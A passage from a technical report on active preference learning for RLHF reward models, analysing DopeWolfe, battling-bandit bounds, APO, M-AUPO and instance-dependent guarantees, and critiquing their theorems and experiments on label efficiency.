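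Choosing the pairs freely can't make up for missing responses. Both designs estimate the sum of the two weights with the same variance, $100/n$, because all four answers have nearly the same total amount of the two features. Adding a fifth answer that has neither feature, and comparing it with $a$ half the time and $b$ the other half, reduces this variance to $4/n$.

The advantage of free pairing also depends on the range of rewards. If the weights have length at most one, the usual assumption in the theory, $p(1-p)$ stays between 0.17 and 0.25 for every pair that either design uses, and the second design remains far better. If the weights are instead (5, −5), $a$ beats $d$ by nine points, and almost every labeller makes the same choice. The true variance for $a$ against $b$ is then about $10{,}000/n$ under the second design. It is only about $510/n$ under the first, because $a$ beats $c$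 by only one point. A learner that can form any pair tends to pick lopsided pairs like $a$ and $d$.

### Seventeen trillion sets

A person can check all six pairs of four responses by hand, but 100 responses can form about 17 trillion different sets of ten. A computer that scored a million sets per second would need 200 days to score them all once, and an optimisation method has to do this repeatedly. Storing one probability per set, at eight bytes each, would take 138 terabytes.

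Thekumparampil and colleagues designed DopeWolfe (2024) for this problem. It uses the Frank-Wolfe method to maximise the same determinant as Dope, assigning a probability to every possible set of $K$ responses.

1. The learner computes a score $z^\top V^{-1}z$ for every pair of responses, where $V$ is the current design matrix and $z$ the pair's feature difference.
2. It draws $R$ sets at random from all the possible ones. The score of a set is the sum of its pair scores.
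3. It takes the set $S$ with the highest score and finds the share $\alpha$ of the probability that, moved to $S$, increases $\log\det V$ the most.
4. It multiplies all the existing probabilities by $1-\alpha$, adds $\alpha$ to the probability of $S$, and updates $V^{-1}$.

The four answers illustrate this procedure, with pairs as the sets and no random draw. The starting point is the design for the given pairs, whose scores are in the third column of the table above. The highest score is 100, for $\{a,b\}$, and the best share to give that pair is about 49%. Giving it that share raises the determinant of $V$ from 0.0004 to 0.0101. The score of $\{a,b\}$ then drops to 2, and $\{a,d\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ have the highest score, 3.6, so one of them comes next. Later steps keep moving probability from the other pairs to $\{a,d\}$ and $\{b,c\}$, and the determinant approaches its maximum of 0.0324.

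If the labeller ranked three responses at a time, the same six pair scores would be enough, because a set's score is the sum of its pair scores. The first score of $\{a,b,c\}$ would be 100 + 2 + 82 = 184. The learner therefore caches the pair scores. With 100 responses there are only 4,950 pairs, and the score of any set of ten is the sum of 45 pair scores.

The learner also updates the inverse of $V$ instead of recomputing it from scratch. Adding one set changes $V$ in only a few directions, and the Woodbury identity gives the new inverse after such a low-rank change. The search for $\alpha$ uses the same shortcut. It starts with the interval $[0, 1]$ and shrinks it by a factor of 1.618 with each evaluation. Thekumparampil and colleagues report that 76 steps reach a precision of $10^{-16}$.

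The low-rank updates save a larger share of the computation when there are more features, $d$. By their formulas, with sets of ten, an update takes a little over half as many operations as a full inversion at $d=98$ and would take about a ninetieth as many at $d=4{,}096$. Most of the saving at $d=98$ comes from sampling. Leaving out constants, a full step takes about 90 million operations when $R$ is 100,000, compared with 780 trillion for scoring every set. In the version published in 2025, Thekumparampil and colleagues give the complexity of a step as $O(N^2+K^2)$, which shows only how it grows with the number of responses and the size of the sets.

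Finally, the learner stores only the sets that have positive probability, which number at most 201 after 200 steps from a single starting set.

### Does random sampling find good enough sets?

A sample of 100,000 sets contains the best of the 17 trillion about once in 173 million steps. The convergence proof counts only those steps as progress. It shows that the number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best $\log\det V$ is of order

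$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\max\left(1,\binom{N}{K}\Big/R\right).$$

With the constants that Thekumparampil and colleagues give, this comes to more than a trillion steps for a problem with 98 features. They report convergence after 200 steps on one dataset and 1,500 on another, and they attribute the gap between theory and experiment to a loose bound in the proof. This is plausible because, although the sample almost never contains the best set, the chance that it contains at least one of the top 0.01% is above 99.99%, and a set that good probably raises the determinant nearly as much.

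The proof also assumes that the starting design covers every direction. The experiments begin with one random set, which cannot cover them all, so the learner adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $V$ to make it invertible.

Confirming that the result is optimal is harder than it was with given lists. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz test requires the largest variance over all sets, and there are 17 trillion sets, too many for the learner to check. If none of 100,000 newly drawn sets has a variance above $1.05d$, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.003% of all sets do, though that could still be 500 million sets. This is probably good enough for a labelling budget, but it is weaker than the certificate Dope gives for a list of 800.

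### What the DopeWolfe experiments compare

Thekumparampil and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on Nectar and two search datasets. TREC-DL comes from the TREC deep learning track, and BEIR-COVID is a packaged version of TREC-COVID. Both search datasets have 100 candidate passages per question, while Nectar has seven answers.

| | Simulated labels | Existing rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | One each from BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL, 30,000 from Nectar | From BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL |
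| Source of the labels | Plackett-Luce model with random weights | Fixed rankings in the data, without noise |
| Features | 100 | 98 for BEIR-COVID, 78 for TREC-DL |
| Rankings collected | 100 to 1,000 | 25 for BEIR-COVID, 500 for TREC-DL |
| Compared with | Uniform sampling and two clustering methods | Uniform sampling |
| Runs | 100 | 10 |

In the first experiment, simulated labellers ranked two or three responses at a time, and four in an additional test on the two search datasets. Of the two clustering baselines, DBSCAN groups sets that lie close together in feature space, and $m$-medoids picks $m$ representative sets. The researchers gave $m$-medoids an advantage by setting $m$ to the number of sets in DopeWolfe's design.

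DopeWolfe had the lowest ranking loss on all three datasets. DBSCAN did no better than uniform sampling and sometimes did worse. Neither clustering method was consistently better than the other, and $m$-medoids could not run on Nectar because it needed 2 terabytes of memory for pairs and 8 for sets of three. Thekumparampil and colleagues describe some of the label savings, including those on Nectar, as an order of magnitude.

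These labels follow the learner's model exactly, as in the Dope experiments, and they are further from real preferences because the weights are random numbers instead of a fit to people's choices. The BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL problems are also smaller than their 100 features suggest. The features are products of ten numbers for the question and ten for the passage. With only one question, the question's numbers never change, so the passages differ in at most ten directions and the learner in effect has ten weights to estimate.

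The second experiment uses what the researchers call real feedback, but the labels came from existing rankings of all 100 passages, so a given set always had the same order. The researchers therefore took the sets with the highest probability instead of drawing sets at random. DopeWolfe again had a lower ranking loss than uniform sampling, and both methods improved as the sets grew.

A developer can't use these results to set a labelling budget. If labels have no noise and never contradict each other, merge sort's 573 comparisons are enough to find the exact order of 100 passages without using any features. Sorting 500 sets of ten the same way could take 12,500 comparisons. The task is also easier because there are 98 features for 100 passages, which lets a linear reward reproduce almost any order. A low loss on these passages therefore does not show that the weights would rank new ones well.

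It is also doubtful that all of this feedback came from people. NIST's assessors use four grades, which leaves many ties among 100 passages. Yet Thekumparampil and colleagues mention ties only for BEIR-COVID and say that the TREC-DL scores are very close together, which would fit a retrieval system's scores better than human grades. The experiment does show that the selected sets determine a fixed ranking better than random sets do, but it does not show how well the method works with people who hesitate, make mistakes or disagree.

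The run times come from BEIR-COVID with sets of three, on a machine with 128 virtual processors and a terabyte of memory.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| DopeWolfe, 1,000 steps | 1,647 |
| DopeWolfe, 100 steps | 165 |
| DBSCAN, three smallest distance thresholds | 37 to 40 each |
| DBSCAN, threshold 0.01 | 69 |
| DBSCAN, threshold 0.1 | 1,346 |
| DBSCAN, threshold 1 | 3,397 |

Thekumparampil and colleagues compare 1,647 seconds for 1,000 steps of DopeWolfe with 4,927 seconds for DBSCAN, but the DBSCAN figure is the total for all six thresholds they tried to find the best one. A single DBSCAN run with a small threshold is over 40 times faster than 1,000 steps of DopeWolfe, and uniform sampling takes almost no time. They add that 100 steps of DopeWolfe usually perform about as well as 1,000. Even 1,000 steps take less than half an hour, so for most developers computing the design will cost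 little compared with the labels.

### Picking a favourite or ranking the whole set

A developer who chooses the sets must also decide how many responses to show and what to ask about them. Many products show several responses and record only the one the user picks. A larger set would then seem to teach the learner more, because the user preferred the chosen response to more alternatives.

It barely does. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study a learner that chooses sets of $k$ responses from a pool of $n$, sees only the winner each time, and may use all earlier labels to choose the next set. Responses share no features, so each has its own value. The learner must find a response that would beat the best one with probability above $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, and must succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$. They prove that in the worst case every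 such learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

labels. The size of the sets does not appear in the formula.

One of their algorithms shows why. It keeps a current champion and puts it in a set with $k-1$ new responses. Labellers choose from that set $\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$ times, and if the most frequent winner is clearly better than the champion, that winner becomes the champion. The algorithm then moves on to the next $k-1$ responses. With 100 responses, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, comparing pairs takes 99 rounds of about 3,300 labels each, or 328,000 in total. Using sets of ten takes only 11 rounds, but each needs about 16,600 labels, for a total of 182,000. Larger sets need fewer rounds, but every response wins less often, so each round needs more labels. The saving is a factor of 1.8, and it stays below 2 however large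 the sets become.

The lower bound depends on the same balance. Saha and Gopalan take a pool in which one response is slightly better than the others, which are all equal, and ask how many labels it takes to rule out that some other response is the best. Only sets that contain that other response provide evidence. In a set of $k$ nearly equal responses, it wins about one time in $k$, so a label provides about $1/k$ as much information about it. But each label tests $k$ responses at once, so the two effects cancel.

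This worst case assumes that the responses are almost equally good. If labellers always picked the best response, 11 sets of ten would be enough to find the best of 100, compared with 99 pairs. Large sets can therefore help in an early round that removes obviously bad responses, even if labellers report only the winner, but they help much less once the remaining responses are close in quality.

If labellers instead rank their top $m$ responses, the lower bound falls by a factor of $m$, because each pick in the ranking adds about as much information as the first. Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that match this bound up to logarithmic factors.

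A calculation with Fisher information gives the approximate size of the gain. If all the responses are equally good and the sets cover the pool evenly, a ranking of the top $m$ out of $k$ is worth

$$2\left(m-\sum_{s=k-m+1}^{k}\frac1s\right)$$

pairwise comparisons.

| Label | Worth in pairwise comparisons | Worth per response read |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Winner of 4 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
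| Ranking of 4 | 3.8 | 0.96 |
| Winner of 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Top 3 of 10 | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| Ranking of 10 | 14.1 | 1.41 |

Picking the winner from a set of ten responses provides less evidence than two pairwise comparisons, even though the winner has beaten nine rivals. Software that splits this label into nine independent pairs overstates the evidence by a factor of five. The top three provide almost exactly three times as much evidence as the winner alone. A full ranking provides about eight times as much, instead of ten, because the later picks come from smaller sets and there is no choice left to make for the last response.

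The last column matters if reading takes most of a labeller's time, as it did in Hui and Berberich's experiment. Picking the best of ten answers gives less information per answer read than comparing pairs. Ranking all ten gives almost three times as much as comparing pairs, assuming that people can rank ten long answers as carefully as two. Thekumparampil and colleagues doubt that, and keep $K$ small because people can't give high-quality judgments on many choices at once. Ranking four answers already gives nearly twice as much information per answer read as comparing pairs, and is much easier than ranking ten.

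The same rule holds when the learner has to order the whole pool. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, prove that when each label gives only the winner, the number of labels is of order $\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac n\delta$ for every set size, and that ranking the top $m$ again reduces it by a factor of $m$. The lower bounds here cover algorithms that treat all responses alike, however they are numbered. The learner first finds a response that is close to the best and uses it as a pivot. It divides the others into groups of $k-1$, adds the pivot to each group, and sorts all the responses by how often they beat the pivot. With 100 responses, it needs only 99 scores instead of estimates for all 4,950 pairs.

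Two responses from different groups never appear together, so their estimated order depends entirely on the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose one set contains the bare Ramaphosa answer and the cautious one, and another contains the same two answers plus a near copy of the bare one. Under the model, the odds of the bare answer against the cautious one are 2.7 to 1 in both sets. But labellers who see no difference between the copies may split their votes between them, while the cautious answer still gets 27% of the votes. The odds then fall to 1.4 to 1, and the learner estimates the difference in reward as 0.31 instead of 1. More labels on the same set would not correct this error.

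## Choosing responses round by round as prompts arrive

Dope and DopeWolfe choose all their queries before the first label arrives. A learner that waits for each label before choosing the next query can use what it has learned so far, including which comparisons are likely to be close. It can also work when nobody knows the prompts in advance, as in a service that collects preferences while people use it.

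APO, by Das and colleagues, chooses both the prompt and the two responses in every round. M-AUPO, by Lee and colleagues (2025), cannot choose the prompt but can show more than two responses at once.

### Asking about the most uncertain pair

APO keeps an estimate $\hat\theta_t$ of the weights and a matrix $H_t$, the Fisher information from the labels so far plus a small term $\lambda I$. As with a finished dataset, the standard error $\sqrt{z^\top H_t^{-1}z}$ measures the uncertainty of a pair with feature difference $z$. In each round the learner chooses the most uncertain pair across all prompts and refits the weights by maximum likelihood after receiving its label. After $T$ rounds it averages all its estimates, and the final policy picks the response with the highest reward under the averaged weights.

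Das and colleagues object that the method of Mehta and colleagues chooses the second response at random, because a labeller will almost always prefer the first and the label will provide little information.

They prove that APO's suboptimality gap, measured on the worst prompt, is at most of order

$$d\sqrt{\kappa/T},$$

leaving out logarithms and powers of the limit $S$ on the length of the weight vector. Here $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, the same quantity as $1/\gamma$ in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. The bound for the method of Mehta and colleagues grows with $\kappa$ itself, so for $S=5$ the square root reduces the factor from about 22,000 to 148.

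In the proof, $z$ is the feature difference between the best response to a given prompt and the one the policy picks. The policy's estimated reward for its pick is at least as high as for the best response, so the reward it loses is at most the error in the estimated difference. That error is at most of order $\sqrt d$ times the uncertainty of $z$, and the uncertainty of $z$ never exceeds that of the pair the learner chose. Each label reduces the uncertainty along the feature difference of the labeled pair, so the uncertainty of the chosen pairs falls, on average, as $\sqrt{\kappa d/T}$.

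### A prompt that random sampling misses

Das and colleagues also prove that a learner can fail if it picks prompts uniformly at random, even if it chooses the responses freely. In their example, every prompt has only two responses. The feature difference between them is (1, 0) for every prompt except one rare prompt, where it is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights point halfway between these two directions, so the first response is better by the same amount on every prompt, which is 6.9 points when there are 1,000 prompts.

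Suppose the learner samples 50 prompts. The chance that it never draws the rare prompt is 95%, and so is the chance that all 50 labellers choose the better response. If both happen, the maximum-likelihood estimate puts all its weight on the first feature. It then orders the 999 common pairs correctly but reverses the rare pair, which loses 6.9 points.

APO would ask about the rare prompt by its second round, because after one label on a common prompt, the rare pair has the largest uncertainty. One correct label for each kind of prompt is enough to order every pair.

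Das and colleagues call this the first provable negative result for RLHF with uniformly sampled prompts, but it applies only when there are far fewer labels than prompts and the loss is measured on the worst prompt. They note that the problem becomes trivial once the budget exceeds the number of prompts. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the loss is 0.007 points. APO's guarantee is also useless here, because the rewards are so far apart that $\kappa$ is about a million. With 50 labels the bound comes to hundreds of points, so the theorem doesn't explain why APO does better on this example. That follows from how APO would behave there.

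For experiments, Das and colleagues use a simpler version that starts from a fixed pool of prompts with two responses each and picks the most uncertain pairs in batches. It replaces $H_t$ with the design matrix, which takes less computation to update and doesn't depend on the labels. If the features stay fixed, the learner could choose every query before seeing any labels, so this version is active but not adaptive. It also updates the matrix only between batches, so a batch can contain many near copies of the same informative pair.

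### Composing a set for the prompt that has arrived

In M-AUPO (Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization), the learner picks at least two and at most $K$ of the available responses for each prompt that arrives, and a labeller ranks them.

When it compares pairs and all prompts are equally likely, this learner is nearly the same as the one that fails in Das and colleagues' example. It would receive the rare prompt about once in 1,000 rounds, and being able to choose responses doesn't help because that prompt has only two. Lee and colleagues can still prove that their method converges because they average the gap over prompts.

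The learner scores a possible set $S$ by its uncertainty. In the rank-breaking version, the score is

$$f_t(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\{a,b\}\subseteq S}\hat p_{ab}(1-\hat p_{ab})\; z_{ab}^\top H_t^{-1}z_{ab},$$

where $z_{ab}$ is the feature difference between responses $a$ and $b$, and $\hat p_{ab}$ the estimated chance that $a$ beats $b$. APO's rule uses only the uncertainty. This score also takes into account how close the contest is likely to be.

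The learner builds the set greedily. It starts with the best pair, repeatedly adds the response that raises the score most, and stops when the set has $K$ responses or when every remaining response would lower the score. This way, it doesn't need to evaluate all possible sets, or even a sample of them.

For example, suppose each answer to the question about the South African president is described by three features: the right name, a caveat and a career summary. The learner's current weights are (2, −1, −1) and $H_t$ is diagonal with entries 100, 50 and 10, so its estimate is most precise for the name and least precise for the summary. Four answers are available. The summary answer below gives the right name and a career summary but no caveat.

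| Pair | Estimated difference in reward | Squared uncertainty | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, summary | 0 | 0.12 | 0.0300 |
| Summary, Zuma | 1 | 0.11 | 0.0216 |
| Bare, summary | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0197 |
| Cautious, Zuma | 1 | 0.03 | 0.0059 |
| Bare, cautious | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0039 |
| Bare, Zuma | 2 | 0.01 | 0.0010 |

The learner starts with the cautious and summary answers, whose score is 0.0300/2 = 0.0150. APO would choose the same pair for this prompt, because that pair has the largest uncertainty. Including the bare answer would add 0.0039 + 0.0197 to the numerator and give a score of 0.0179. Including the Zuma answer instead would add 0.0059 + 0.0216 and give 0.0192, so the learner chooses the Zuma answer. If $K$ is 3, the labeller ranks those three and never sees the bare answer, which the learner believes is the best. If $K$ is 4, the learner also includes the bare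 answer, which raises the score to 0.0205.

The learner usually fills the sets. If all contests were equally close, the score would be proportional to the sum of the squared distances between the responses and their average, and adding a response can't reduce that sum. The learner rejects a response only if its contests would be lopsided. For instance, a response that the learner rates six points below each of the first three would contribute only 0.0015, even if every pair had a squared uncertainty of 0.2, and the score would drop from 0.0192 to 0.0148.

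Once the ranking arrives, the learner splits it into pairs and takes a small online mirror descent step for each pair. These steps need the same amount of computation however much data has accumulated, whereas maximum likelihood would need more each round because it would have to go back over all earlier rankings.

Lee and colleagues also give a version that uses the full Plackett-Luce likelihood. Its score is an average over all the rankings the labeller might return, and the learner has to approximate this average. Finding the set with the best score is generally NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly for large problems, but the greedy search is enough for the proof.

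### What the bound promises, and after how many rankings

For both versions, Lee and colleagues prove that with high probability the suboptimality gap is at most of order

$$\frac dT\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1{|S_t|}}\;+\;\text{a second term},$$

leaving out logarithms. If every set has $K$ responses, the first term is $d/\sqrt{KT}$. Going from pairs to sets of ten would then give the same gap with a fifth as many rankings.

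Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound: for any sampling method, there are problems on which the learner's gap is at least of order $d/(K\sqrt T)$. With full sets, the upper bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt K$, which is 2.2 for sets of five and 3.2 for sets of ten. They describe this difference inconsistently in their revision of 11 November 2025. In the abstract, they call the lower bound "near-matching", which is reasonable for small sets. In the introduction, they say the bounds agree up to a factor of $K$, which overstates the difference. In the discussion of the theorem, they say the bounds match when all sets are full, which is incorrect.

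The lower bound, not the upper bound, is probably loose. Ranking $K$ responses takes $K-1$ choices. When rewards are nearly equal, as in the problems used to prove the lower bound, no choice can give more information about a direction than the best possible pair does. A ranking then gives at most as much information as $K-1$ well-chosen pairs, so the number of rankings needed should fall by a factor of roughly $K$, as in the upper bound, rather than $K^2$. This agrees with Saha and Gopalan's result for responses without shared features, where ranking the top $m$ reduced the number of labels by a factor of $m$.

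The second term shrinks faster than the first as rankings accumulate, but it starts out very large. It is $d^2K^4e^{6B}/T$ for the Plackett-Luce loss and $d^2e^{6B}/T$ for rank-breaking, where $B$ limits the length of the weight vector. The table calculates this for five features, sets of five and $B=1$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $B=1$, rewards can differ by at most 2, so a bound above 2 is uninformative.

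| | Plackett-Luce loss | Rank-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings before the bound falls below 2 | About 3 million | About 5,000 |
| Rankings before the first term is the larger | About $8\times10^{12}$ | About $2\times10^{7}$ |
| First term at that point | 0.0000008 | 0.0005 |

No labelling project collects eight trillion rankings. One could conceivably collect twenty million, but by then the gap is already negligible for most purposes. Before that point, the larger part of the rank-breaking bound doesn't depend on $K$, and the larger part of the Plackett-Luce bound gets worse as $K^4$. So the abstract's claim that "larger subsets directly lead to improved performance" holds for the bound only when the number of rankings is very large. With 2,048 features, the number Lee and colleagues use for real text, the rank-breaking figure rises to about three trillion.

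The rank-breaking theorem also requires at least $e^{K^2/d}$ rounds. With five features, that is 148 rounds for sets of five and nearly 500 million for sets of ten.

The bounds are too loose to show whether larger sets help early on. Still, the second term gives Lee and colleagues a theoretical argument for rank-breaking, which avoids the factor $K^4$ and needs no average over rankings. This doesn't conflict with Zhu and colleagues' large-sample result favouring the full likelihood, because Lee and colleagues compare upper bounds and the computation required, not the errors of the two estimators.

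### Is the exponential factor unavoidable?

Das and colleagues believe the factor $\sqrt\kappa$ in APO's bound can't be removed, because the gap is measured in reward rather than in the probability of winning a comparison. Lee and colleagues argue that exponential factors like this come from loose analysis.

Their argument divides the rounds into two groups. In warm-up rounds, the learner is still very uncertain about some pair. In the others, the estimates are accurate enough that the response the policy picks is at most one point worse than the best. A comparison between two responses that close can't be very lopsided, so $1/(p(1-p))$ stays below 14 however wide the overall range of rewards is. The exponential factor therefore applies only to the warm-up rounds, which are few enough that their contribution ends up in the second term. The division is used only in the proof, and Lee and colleagues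 say that it would work for most existing methods without changing the algorithms.

In the long run they seem to be right, at least for the average gap they measure. With a realistic budget, the exponential factor remains, and it is 403 for $B=1$ and about ten trillion for $B=5$. A developer whose labellers are nearly unanimous on some comparisons can take little reassurance from either theorem.

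### Do longer rankings weaken a guarantee?

Lee and colleagues criticise earlier work because its guarantees fail to improve with longer rankings and can even get worse. Their comparison, with the last row simplified to full sets, looks like this:

| Guarantee | Who composes the sets | Error measured | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Given | Suboptimality gap | $e^BK^2\sqrt{d/T}$ |
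| Mukherjee and colleagues | Given | Prediction error | $e^BK^3d/\sqrt T$ |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues | The learner picks $K$ | Prediction error | $e^BK^3d/\sqrt T$ |
| Lee and colleagues | The learner picks up to $K$ | Suboptimality gap | $d/\sqrt{KT}$, first term only |

The criticism accurately describes the formulas, but Zhu and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues had already attributed much of the dependence on $K$ to their proofs. In the experiments with Dope and DopeWolfe, ranking loss also tended to fall as sets grew, the opposite of what the bounds suggest, though for Dope the differences were within the noise.

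The table is also somewhat unfair to Zhu and colleagues, because it lists only their bound for the full likelihood and omits their bound for rank-breaking, which does not change as rankings get longer.

The table omits the coverage factor from the bounds for responses fixed in advance, which makes those bounds look tighter than they are. M-AUPO's bound has no such factor because the learner collects the coverage it needs. This difference may matter more than the power of $K$ to someone deciding whether control over the sets is worth the effort.

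Lee and colleagues describe their theorem as the first in preference-based reinforcement learning to show an explicit benefit from larger sets with ranking feedback. Saha and Gopalan had already shown a similar benefit in 2018 for bandit problems in which responses share no features. M-AUPO adds shared features and changing prompts, so the learner can also use a ranking for one prompt to learn about others.

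### How M-AUPO did in experiments

The 2025 experiments with synthetic data used five features, 100 prompts and 100 responses, with random true weights of length at most one. Lee and colleagues measured the gap every 25 rounds and averaged it over 20 runs. The gap shrank for both versions of the method as they raised the maximum set size. Rank-breaking did better than the full likelihood. They attributed this to errors in approximating the average over rankings.

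This is the same setting as in the calculation above, with five features and $B=1$, so larger sets help in practice far earlier than the theorem can explain.

For sets of five, M-AUPO clearly beat all three methods it was compared with at the end of the run, but the comparisons aren't equally informative.

| Baseline | How it picks responses | Disadvantage against M-AUPO |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Five at random | None in set size |
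| Best&Ref | The response with the highest estimated reward, plus a random one | Gets a comparison of two instead of a ranking of five |
| DopeWolfe | By a design for each prompt separately | Can't use labels from one prompt for another |

Lee and colleagues attribute DopeWolfe's poor result to running it separately on 100 prompts, which wastes most of the information in the labels about the shared weights. The experiment shows that sharing information across prompts is valuable, but it doesn't show that choosing sets adaptively beats a precomputed design that also shares information. Best&Ref is also at a disadvantage because it receives one comparison per round, while M-AUPO receives a ranking worth several. Uniform sampling is therefore a cleaner test of M-AUPO's selection rule than either DopeWolfe or Best&Ref. The baselines don't include APO, although its rule for picking a pair would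 work when the learner doesn't choose the prompts.

Lee and colleagues also used 5,000 prompts each from TREC-DL and Nectar. They took 2,048 features from the last hidden layer of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, and used the scores from a reward model based on Mistral-7B as the true rewards. They report that M-AUPO again improved with larger sets of responses and did better than the existing methods. This test is harder in one respect than the simulations for Dope and DopeWolfe, because the true rewards come from a separate neural network and need not be linear in the learner's features. But no person ranked anything for the experiment, so it doesn't test whether people would rank less reliably when tired from reading five long answers.

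The two datasets also differ greatly in how many sets of responses the learner can choose from. A learner that shows five responses can form 75 million sets from the 100 passages for a TREC-DL question, but only 21 from the seven answers to a Nectar question.

### Guarantees that depend on how close the responses are

The bounds for APO and M-AUPO are worst-case bounds for problems of a given size, so they are the same whether the best response leads by two points or by a hundredth of a point. An instance-dependent guarantee takes the actual differences into account. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, give what they believe is the first such guarantee for active preference learning. A later version of the paper is titled *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, the title used earlier in this report for its greedy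 rule for given pairs.

Their learner has a fixed list of prompts with two responses each. It decides after every batch of labels which pairs to ask about next, and it must put all the pairs in the right order with probability at least $1-\delta$. If it knew the true weights $\theta^*$, it would divide its labels among the pairs so as to minimise

$$\max_{z}\;\frac{z^\top H^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2},$$

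where $H$ is the average Fisher information per label under that division. The denominator, which a G-optimal design leaves out, is the squared difference in reward. Zhao and Jun write $\rho^*$ for the smallest value the learner can achieve, and the main term in their bound on the number of labels is proportional to it.

Suppose each of ten pairs isolates a different feature. The responses differ by one point in nine of the pairs and by 0.1 in the tenth. Splitting the labels evenly gives a value of about 4,010. The best split puts 90% of the labels on the tenth pair and gives a value of 447, so it needs about a ninth as many labels. If all ten differences were equal, an even split would be best.

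The learner doesn't know the differences, so it works in stages. It first collects a warm-up sample from a G-optimal design. After each later stage, it drops the pairs whose estimated difference is above a threshold, then halves the threshold and computes a new design for the pairs that remain.

Zhao and Jun compare $\rho^*$ with a lower bound for every method that is reliable on all problems of this kind. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the two differ by at most a factor of $1/(8p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the favoured response's chance of winning the most lopsided comparison the problem allows. This factor is 1.2 when rewards differ by up to two points, but about 2,750 when they differ by up to ten. The "nearly optimal" guarantee therefore depends exponentially on the reward range, much like the bounds that Lee and colleagues criticise.

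The warm-up also requires many labels: with 100 pairs, five features, differences of up to two points and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives well over a million before the adaptive part begins. The learner must know in advance how strongly one response can be preferred over another. Zhao and Jun offer the greedy rule as the practical alternative because it needs neither the warm-up nor that knowledge.

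They also object to the suboptimality gap as a measure because it ignores mistakes about the responses below the top one. A developer who uses the reward model to train a language model needs the reward model to tell those responses apart too, and the bounds for APO and M-AUPO don't guarantee that it can.

M-AUPO favours close contests only slightly, through the factor $p(1-p)$ in its score. The factor is 0.249 for a difference of 0.1 and 0.197 for a difference of one point, whereas dividing by the squared difference gives the closer pair 100 times the weight. Which weighting is better depends on how much a mistake matters. If the system only has to give users a good answer, choosing the worse of two responses that differ by 0.1 loses only a tenth of a point, and using 90% of the label budget to avoid that would be wasteful.

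## Testing whether selection saves labels on language-model data

The theoretical bounds are too loose to show how many labels a selection rule would save. The experiments with Dope, DopeWolfe and M-AUPO used artificial labels or existing rankings. Since 2025, several groups have tested selection while training reward models or language models. Their results conflict, partly because they tested different rules and gave the learner different amounts of control over the responses.

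### Hiding labels that already exist

The usual test needs no new labels. Researchers take a dataset in which people have already compared two answers to each prompt and hide the labels. The selection rule then picks, say, 500 pairs out of 10,000. The researchers reveal the labels for those pairs, train a model on them, and compare it with a model trained on randomly picked pairs. If 500 selected pairs work as well as 1,000 random ones, the rule has halved the number of labels needed.

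Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, study this setting for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without first fitting a separate reward model. It treats

$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}$$

as the reward of a response, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, and adjusts $\pi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

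Kveton and colleagues choose pairs by treating the last layer of the network as a linear model with fixed features and computing a D-optimal design for it. They prove that the error in the estimated log odds shrinks roughly as $d/\sqrt n$, and they also report good results on language models.

They describe two versions of the problem, both starting from prompts with two given answers each. In the online version, nobody has labelled the pairs yet, so good selection saves labelling. In the offline version, every pair is already labelled, and the learner picks a subset to save training time. A good offline result doesn't show that the developer could have bought fewer labels, especially if the selection rule used the existing labels, as one of their two algorithms does.

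Both versions test only selection among given sets, even if the paper describes the method as active learning for choosing comparisons. Zhao and Jun also select among given pairs, and they report gains in reward-model accuracy and in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model picks the best of N answers. The terms "active" and "offline" can apply to the same work. For example, *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the methods of Das and colleagues and of Mehta and colleagues as active learning formulated as an offline bandit problem.

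A stored dataset usually has one label per pair, so the learner can't get a second label for the same pair. In the rare-list example, Dope's design used half its labels on a single list, which would be impossible in a test on such a dataset. Kveton and colleagues build this restriction into their theory by allowing at most one label per prompt, which requires them to assume that the prompts and answers are diverse enough.

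The dataset also has no labels for pairs it doesn't contain, so researchers need a new source of labels once the learner can form its own pairs or write its own answers. In all the experiments below, these new labels come from a model or a formula rather than a person.

### Classical designs on reward-model features

*Reviving The Classics* (February 2025) lets the learner choose which pairs to label, but only from stored answers. It uses Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data, with ten answers stored for each of 40,000 prompts. In each round, the researchers draw 500 prompts, which gives 22,500 possible pairs, and keep a random 20,000. A selection rule picks between 125 and 1,000 of these, an existing reward model labels the selected pairs, and the researchers retrain a small neural network that predicts rewards from a language model's embeddings. They repeat this with three language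 models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and five random seeds.

The study compares eight selection rules, including these:

| Rule | Pairs it selects |
|---|---|
| D-optimal | Those that add most to the determinant of the Fisher information, with $p(1-p)$ from the current model |
| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, but also counting the information from earlier labels |
| Design matrix | Those that add most to the determinant without the factor $p(1-p)$, much like Dope |
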